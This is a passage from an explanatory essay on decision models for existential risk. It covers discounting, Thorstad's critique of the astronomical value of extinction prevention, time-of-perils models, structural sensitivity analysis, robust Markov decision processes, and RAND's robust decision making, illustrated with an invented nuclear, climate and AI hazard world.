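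Discounting matters because the two benefits arrive at different times. The climate action mostly postpones damage, because once AI is advanced the planner turns to the nuclear hazard, and a stable climate then has a 30 per cent chance of damage every decade. Early climate protection therefore brings a few better decades fairly soon, whereas survival also brings all the decades after them. Without discounting, survival becomes 2.9 times as valuable, while the advantage of a stable climate becomes only 2.2 times as large. The best first action changes when the discount factor β reaches about 0.93 a decade, equivalent to a discount rate of about 0.75 per cent a year.

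Removing the effect of climate on war gives the planner less reason to prevent climate damage. A damaged climate still makes each decade worth 0.15 less, but it no longer makes war more likely.

Reporting only the best action would exaggerate the differences between these versions, because the two actions are almost equally good in each. A planner who does not discount and wrongly starts with the climate loses 0.3 per cent of the total value, or about 1 per cent of the best policy's gain over doing nothing. The choice could therefore reasonably depend on something the model leaves out, such as which programme is cheaper or easier to reverse. The advice for later decades is firmer, because in all three versions the planner should work on the nuclear hazard once AI is advanced.

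### What one more century is worth

Without discounting, the value of the future depends on how long it lasts. Toby Ord proposed a very simple model of this, which Tom Adamczewski and David Thorstad developed further. Thorstad sets it out in *High risk, low reward*. Each century that humanity survives has the same value v, each century carries the same extinction risk r, and nothing has value after extinction. The expected value of the future is

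V = v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20 per cent a century, the future is worth four centuries. At 0.1 per cent it is worth 999.

Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. People who survive it gain this century and then face the same prospects as before, so survival is worth v + v(1 − r)/r, which equals v/r. The action is therefore worth

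fr × v/r = fv.

Halving the risk is worth half a century whether it falls from 20 to 10 per cent or from 2 to 1, because the starting level of risk cancels out. Halving a higher risk is more likely to save the world, but the future that follows is expected to be shorter.

Many people find this surprising, because they expect prevention to be worth more when the danger is larger. If the cut in risk is measured in percentage points, its value actually falls as the risk rises. A cut of one point is worth 0.01v/r, which is a twentieth of a century at a risk of 20 per cent and half a century at 2 per cent. Thorstad concludes that pessimism about extinction does not support the common claim that preventing it has astronomical value, and may undermine that claim.

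He tries several ways to rescue the claim. If the values of successive centuries rise in the proportions 1, 2, 3 and so on, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent, is still worth only half of the present century's value. If all centuries are equally valuable but the action cuts the risk by a tenth in every one of them, it is worth five-ninths of the present century's value.

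### If the danger passes

A later fall in risk does much more. Suppose that the present is a time of perils, in which the risk stays at r for N centuries and then drops permanently to a much lower level. If the safe future that follows is worth V_safe, the cut is now worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × V_safe.

The first term is the gain during the dangerous centuries and is always less than fv. The second is the extra chance of surviving this century, multiplied by the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous ones and by the value of the safer centuries that follow. The table gives Thorstad's results, in centuries of value, for a 10 per cent cut in a 20 per cent risk. If the risk never fell, the same cut would be worth 0.1.

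| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

Heavy spending on safety makes sense only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first has good reason to spend heavily on safety, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

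Thorstad doubts that such a fall in risk is coming. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the risk from all natural causes this century at 1 in 10,000, compared with a total risk of 1 in 6. An engineered disease or a hostile AI could probably reach a colony on Mars. Thorstad also questions the economic argument that richer societies will spend enough to make themselves safe, because countries have little incentive to pay for protection that everyone shares and because safety technology can itself be dangerous. For example, a system built to deflect asteroids could be used to send one towards the Earth. He leaves aside the argument that advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period, the argument that matters most for a model containing AI.

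Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* uses years instead of centuries and lets the effect of an action last for any length of time. In one example, the risk of extinction is 0.2229 per cent a year for a century, or one in five overall, and then falls to 0.01 per cent a year. The world ends after 10,000 years at the latest. Halving the risk for the first five years is worth 28.6 years of life at today's value. If the risk never fell, the same action would be worth about 2.5 years, or half of the five years it covers, as the simple model predicts.

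The result also depends on the end date. The value has not yet settled at a horizon of 10,000 years, although Muñoz Morán suggests that this world could be thought of as lasting forever because the value settles as the horizon grows. With no end date, the same formula gives about 45 years.

### One danger among several

The value of reducing one risk depends on the total risk. In the simple model, if one danger contributes b to a total risk of r a century, cutting it by a fraction f is worth f × b/r centuries. Halving a nuclear risk of 2 per cent a century is worth a quarter of a century if the total is 4 per cent, but only a twentieth of a century if the total is 20 per cent.

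Cost estimates often leave out the risk from other catastrophes. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) shows how much this matters for a published biosecurity estimate. Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to lower the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 per cent of its level. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. With a biological risk of 2 per cent a century, the programme saves a year of life for about 13 cents. If the total risk from all sources is 20 per cent a century, people are unlikely to survive for most of those million years, and the cost rises to $50. If the programme also lowers the risk only in the present century, the cost is $250. Together, the two corrections raise the original figure by a factor of about 2,000 without changing the estimate of biological risk.

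Thorstad also warns against measuring success by the chance of surviving a very long period. Raising the chance that humanity lasts a billion years by one in a hundred million is a much larger achievement than it sounds, because for the chance to be even that high, the risk must average less than about two in a million per century. Many writers put the risk for this century at 15 to 20 per cent, and people alive today have little control over what happens in the ten million centuries that follow.

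### Extinction risk as a discount rate

As in the sea wall example, a hazard is a reason to give the future less weight even if nobody prefers the present. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) shows how this discounting differs from the effect of ordinary death. If the yearly chance of extinction is M and the yearly chance that a person dies of something else is m, a selfish person gives next year a weight of (1 − M)(1 − m). The two dangers affect this weight in the same way because either would prevent that person from enjoying the year.

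People who care about their descendants as much as themselves discount the future for the risk of extinction, but not for their own risk of dying from other causes. If births keep the population constant, a family or a planner gives next year a weight of 1 − M, where M is the annual probability of extinction. Other deaths don't lower this weight because somebody else will be alive to benefit. With invented annual rates of 0.1 per cent for extinction and 1.2 per cent for other deaths, a selfish person discounts by about 1.3 per cent a year and the planner by 0.1 per cent.

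Growiec and Prettner draw a paradox from this. When people learn that extinction is more likely, they should become less patient and so less willing to invest in preventing it. Growiec and Prettner make an exception for measures that people believe will lower the risk, because approving such a measure also lowers people's discount rate.

That exception may cover most of the cases that matter. Their model calculates discount rates but does not include decisions about prevention. In the simple model, where a planner can act on this century's risk, the value of a proportional cut does not depend on how high that risk is. But the paradox holds for measures that remove a fixed number of percentage points, and for measures that take a long time to work. A proportional cut that begins one century from now is worth f(1 − r) centuries, because there may be nobody left to benefit from it.

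If the planner discounts only because the world might end, β should cover only the dangers that the model leaves out, such as pandemics. The invented world already includes nuclear and AI hazards, so discounting for them as well would count them twice. If the omitted dangers add up to 0.1 per cent a year, β is 0.99 a decade, and the nuclear action comes first.

### A rate that nobody knows

The figure of 0.1 per cent is the annual chance of extinction used in the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, calculates that at this constant rate humanity would have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century, but less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. The reply argues that the second probability is far too low, because nobody knows that the rate is 0.1 per cent or that it is constant.

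The economist Yew-Kwang Ng suggested that Stern's annual extinction rate of 0.1 per cent was at least ten times too high. If 0.1 and 0.01 per cent are equally likely to be the true rate, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 18 per cent. Using the average of the two rates would give 0.4 per cent. Ismam's chain also understated long-run survival by averaging rates.

The reply also objects to treating every danger as a state risk. AI may be a transition risk, or superintelligence may be impossible, in which case the danger never existed. Nuclear war would probably leave survivors, so it is a poor reason to discount the future as if nobody would be alive then. The author thinks there is perhaps a 5 or 10 per cent chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why not 0.5 or 50 per cent, the author answered that the estimate was a subjective judgement.

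Even so, a small probability that the risk will fall has a large effect. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the risk stays at 20 per cent per century for two centuries and then drops to 0.1 per cent, and a 95 per cent chance that it stays at 20 per cent forever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 0.9 centuries, nine times as much as if the risk were certain to stay at 20 per cent. Thorstad's objections would bring this value back down only if they showed that the time of perils is very improbable, not just unproven.

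The same reasoning can give an infinite expected value if the long-run risk might be arbitrarily close to zero, a point made in *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, a discussion of Muñoz Morán's work. For example, if the risk per century, r, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1 per cent, the average of 1/r is infinite. The future lasts a finite time in every case, but the average depends entirely on extremely low risks, about which there is no evidence. A planner who does not discount may therefore need an end date or some other limit to get an answer, and the choice of limit will largely determine that answer.

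### Changes to the structure

Modellers also make choices that are not numerical inputs, such as how to combine hazards. The original example adds hazards of 8 and 6 per cent to get 14 per cent, although the combined figure would be 13.5 per cent if they were independent. Thorstad also adds his biological and other risks, assuming that the two cannot both strike in the same century. In the invented world, treating the hazards as independent instead of adding them raises the starting value from 3.128 to 3.138 and changes none of the best actions.

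The length of a time step affects the value more. If the planner chooses every year and the yearly probabilities match the original ones over a decade, the starting value falls from 3.128 to 2.920. It falls because a catastrophe also removes the value of the years left in its decade, and the extra danger from advanced AI begins in the year it arrives instead of the next decade. The best action in each state does not change, and the climate action leads the nuclear one by 0.014 instead of 0.011.

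Allowing recovery does change a decision. If survivors of a nuclear war have a 20 per cent chance each decade of rebuilding a world with a damaged climate and limited AI, while an AI catastrophe is still final, the collapsed world is worth 1.08 instead of 0. In a stable climate with advanced AI, the best action is then to halve the AI hazard, which is worth 2.992 against 2.972 for halving the nuclear hazard. Halving the AI hazard still prevents only three percentage points of catastrophe, compared with four for the nuclear hazard, but it is now the better choice because the nuclear losses are partly recoverable. Acting on the climate first is still best, by a wider margin than before.

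The history recorded in the state can affect the results more than any of these. As the second section showed, early groundwork on AI safety becomes the best first action when the state records whether the planner has done it.

A finite horizon has an effect similar to discounting. If the planner sets β to 1 but counts only the next 110 years, the climate action ranks first. With a horizon of 120 years and everything else unchanged, the nuclear action ranks first. Most governments would probably struggle to say which horizon they prefer.

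### Varying one input, several inputs or the whole model

The reruns so far use one-way sensitivity analysis, in which the modeller changes one assumption and keeps the rest. This is easy to do and explain, but it can miss changes that matter only together. In the invented world, raising β to 0.9 leaves the climate action as the best start, and so does lowering the multiplier for a damaged climate's effect on the nuclear hazard from 1.5 to 1.3. With both changes, the nuclear action is better, by 5.271 to 5.256.

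Varying the inputs jointly is meant to find such combinations. The modeller gives each input a range or a probability distribution, draws thousands of sets of values and solves the model for each set. Barrett did this for food storage and asteroid tracking, and Jones for AI safety spending. This gives the share of cases in which each action is best and how much the planner loses by choosing it in the other cases. Drawing the inputs independently, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified, can produce too few of the worst cases.

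Neither test can reveal an error in the form of the model. To find one, the modeller has to compare several models. Muñoz Morán does so with four patterns of risk and five patterns of value. The table shows part of the comparison, for an action that lowers the risk by one ten-thousandth of its level for five years. The figures are years of life at today's value.

| Pattern of risk | Constant value | Value grows with the square of time | Value grows with the cube of time |
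|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.025 | 0.34 |
| High, then permanently low | 0.0089 | 182 | 54,600 |
| High, low, high again, then low | 0.0073 | 147 | 44,100 |
| Gradually declining | 0.0005 | 0.033 | 0.56 |

The action is the same in every cell. A second dangerous period lowers its value by only about a fifth, while switching from constant to cubic growth in value multiplies it by about six million if the danger passes. Cubic growth could describe a civilisation that spreads through space in all directions at a steady speed. The choice of growth assumption matters far more than whether the action lasts five years or six.

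Other comparisons gave similar results. Most of the spread in Sepulveda-Jimenez's estimates of collapse came from the choice of model structure, and in the climate model with five tipping points, the form of the planner's preferences changed the carbon price more than the tipping points did. Muñoz Morán leaves random sampling of the inputs to later work, so the table shows how far apart the models are but not how likely any of them is.

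### Planning for the worst case in a set

A planner who cannot settle on one set of probabilities can use a robust Markov decision process, which replaces the single table of transition probabilities with a set of possible tables. The planner then looks for the policy with the highest expected value under the worst table in the set. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) traces the idea to two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and the other by Nilim and El Ghaoui.

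The problem is much harder to solve than an ordinary MDP. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves that for a general set, even finding the worst case for a given policy can be NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The best policy may also depend on what has happened so far. In one example, a decision maker repeatedly chooses between two actions, knowing that one always leads to a good state and the other to a bad state, but not which is which. Without a memory, the decision maker can do no better than toss a coin every time. With a memory, they can toss a coin once, see the result and choose the good action from then on. With a discount factor of 0.75, this policy is worth 1.34 in the worst case, compared with 0.86 for tossing a coin every time. This kind of learning is less useful against extinction, because nobody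 would survive the first bad result to learn from it.

Modellers usually make the problem manageable by assuming that the set is rectangular, meaning that the worst probabilities in one state put no limit on the probabilities in another. In the strictest version they are also separate for each action. The Bellman equation then needs only one addition:

V(s) = max over a of [r(s) + β × min over P of Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s')].

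The planner picks the best action, on the assumption that nature then picks the worst probabilities available for that state and action.

Assuming the worst case separately for each choice can be too pessimistic if one unknown fact affects several choices. Suppose that the total hazard is 12 per cent, with either 10 points from nuclear risk and 2 from AI risk or the reverse, and that a planner can halve one of the two risks. Halving the larger leaves 7 per cent and halving the smaller leaves 11, so tossing a coin between them leaves an expected 9 per cent whichever split is true. But if the model applies the worst split to each action separately, both actions leave 11 per cent, and so does the coin toss. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) reports that, in general, randomising can help when the uncertainty set is separate only for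 each state, but not when it is also separate for each action.

Researchers have looked for uncertainty sets that give less pessimistic results but keep the problem easy to solve. One family, called r-rectangular, lets a few shared factors drive many of the transitions. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) finds that a problem with an r-rectangular set has the same solution as one with a larger rectangular set. The difficulty of finding less pessimistic sets matters here because a model of linked risks has many shared factors, such as great-power tension.

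### A choice between two actions

The earlier example shows how such rules work. In it, the climate is stable, AI is advanced, and the planner does not know how AI affects the nuclear hazard. The table gives the total hazard after each action except the climate action. An action's regret is how much worse it turns out to be than the better action.

| AI's effect on the nuclear hazard | Nuclear action | AI action | Regret of nuclear action | Regret of AI action |
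|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves it | 7% | 5% | 2 points | 0 |
| None | 8% | 7% | 1 point | 0 |
| Doubles it | 10% | 11% | 0 | 1 point |
| Triples it | 12% | 15% | 0 | 3 points |

If the planner thinks AI could do anything from halving the nuclear hazard to doubling it, the worst-case rule favours the nuclear action, whose worst result is 10 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for the AI action. A rule that minimises the largest regret favours the AI action, whose largest regret is 1 percentage point, compared with 2 for the nuclear action. Both rules favour the nuclear action if AI could also triple the hazard, and the AI action if AI cannot raise the hazard at all.

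### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making, a broader method for problems in which people cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the model. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) explains the method using a climate policy study by Robalino and Lempert.

The analysts simulated how people and firms decide how much energy to use, then compared three policies: a carbon tax, a subsidy for efficient technology, and both together. Data and theory narrowed some inputs to a single number and others only to a range. There were far too many possible combinations to run, so a search program picked 1,611 to represent them. The analysts then varied the five inputs that mattered most to the decision and scored each policy by its regret in each future. The tax and subsidy together could do better than the tax alone if people's preferences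 differed and either new technology became cheaper with scale or people learned about it by using it.

In the last step, analysts search the full range of inputs for futures in which the favoured policy fails. If they find any, they revise the policy or the list of futures and repeat the process, which can lead to options that nobody considered at the start. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* gives the example of a flood wall, for which a first round of analysis might suggest a new layout. The council in the sea wall example would have found its flexible plan this way, by asking why both of its original walls did badly in some futures.

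People who use the method often recommend a policy that performs acceptably in a wide range of futures over one that is best in some of them. Their recommendation can therefore depend on what counts as acceptable. In the table above, if the planner accepts a hazard of up to 10 per cent, the nuclear action is acceptable as long as AI multiplies the nuclear hazard by no more than 2, and the AI action up to a multiplier of 1.75. The planner would then choose the nuclear action. If the limit is 8 per cent, the nuclear action is acceptable up to a multiplier of 1 and the AI action up to 1.25, so the planner would choose the AI action.

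### Whether the probabilities have really gone

Mogensen and Thorstad raise the worry that a measure of robustness closely resembles a probability, even though people turn to robust methods because they think the evidence cannot support probabilities. If an analyst scores a policy by the share of futures in which it does well, every future counts equally, as it would under a uniform probability distribution. The nuclear action in the table is better whenever the multiplier is above 1.5, which is true in a quarter of the futures if the analyst spreads them evenly from 0 to 2, and in three-quarters if the range is 1 to 3. The choice of range therefore affects the result as a forecast would, but is easier to overlook.

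Worst-case rules don't require a planner to count possible futures, but the planner still has to decide which ones to include. If the planner includes them all, some will be worlds in which catastrophe is certain whatever anyone does. Every action then has the same worst case, so the rule can't be used to choose between actions. To make the rule usable, the planner has to exclude some futures as too unlikely to matter, which requires a judgement about probability.

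Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that the worry about hidden probabilities may be answerable. One answer is that setting a boundary requires less than a full probability distribution. Experts in an elicitation might agree that AI is very unlikely to triple the nuclear hazard but disagree about how likely smaller effects are. A worst-case rule needs only the upper limit they agree on.

We think robust decision making is most useful when the analyst does not score the policies at all. Lempert and colleagues say that it reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for the decision maker to consider, rather than determining the best strategy. Robalino and Lempert, for example, mapped which probabilities of severe climate damage and of unusual economic behaviour would favour each policy. In the table, the equivalent finding is that the choice between the two actions depends on whether AI raises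 the nuclear hazard by more than half. The planner still has to judge whether it does, but can ask the experts about that one number instead of the whole model.
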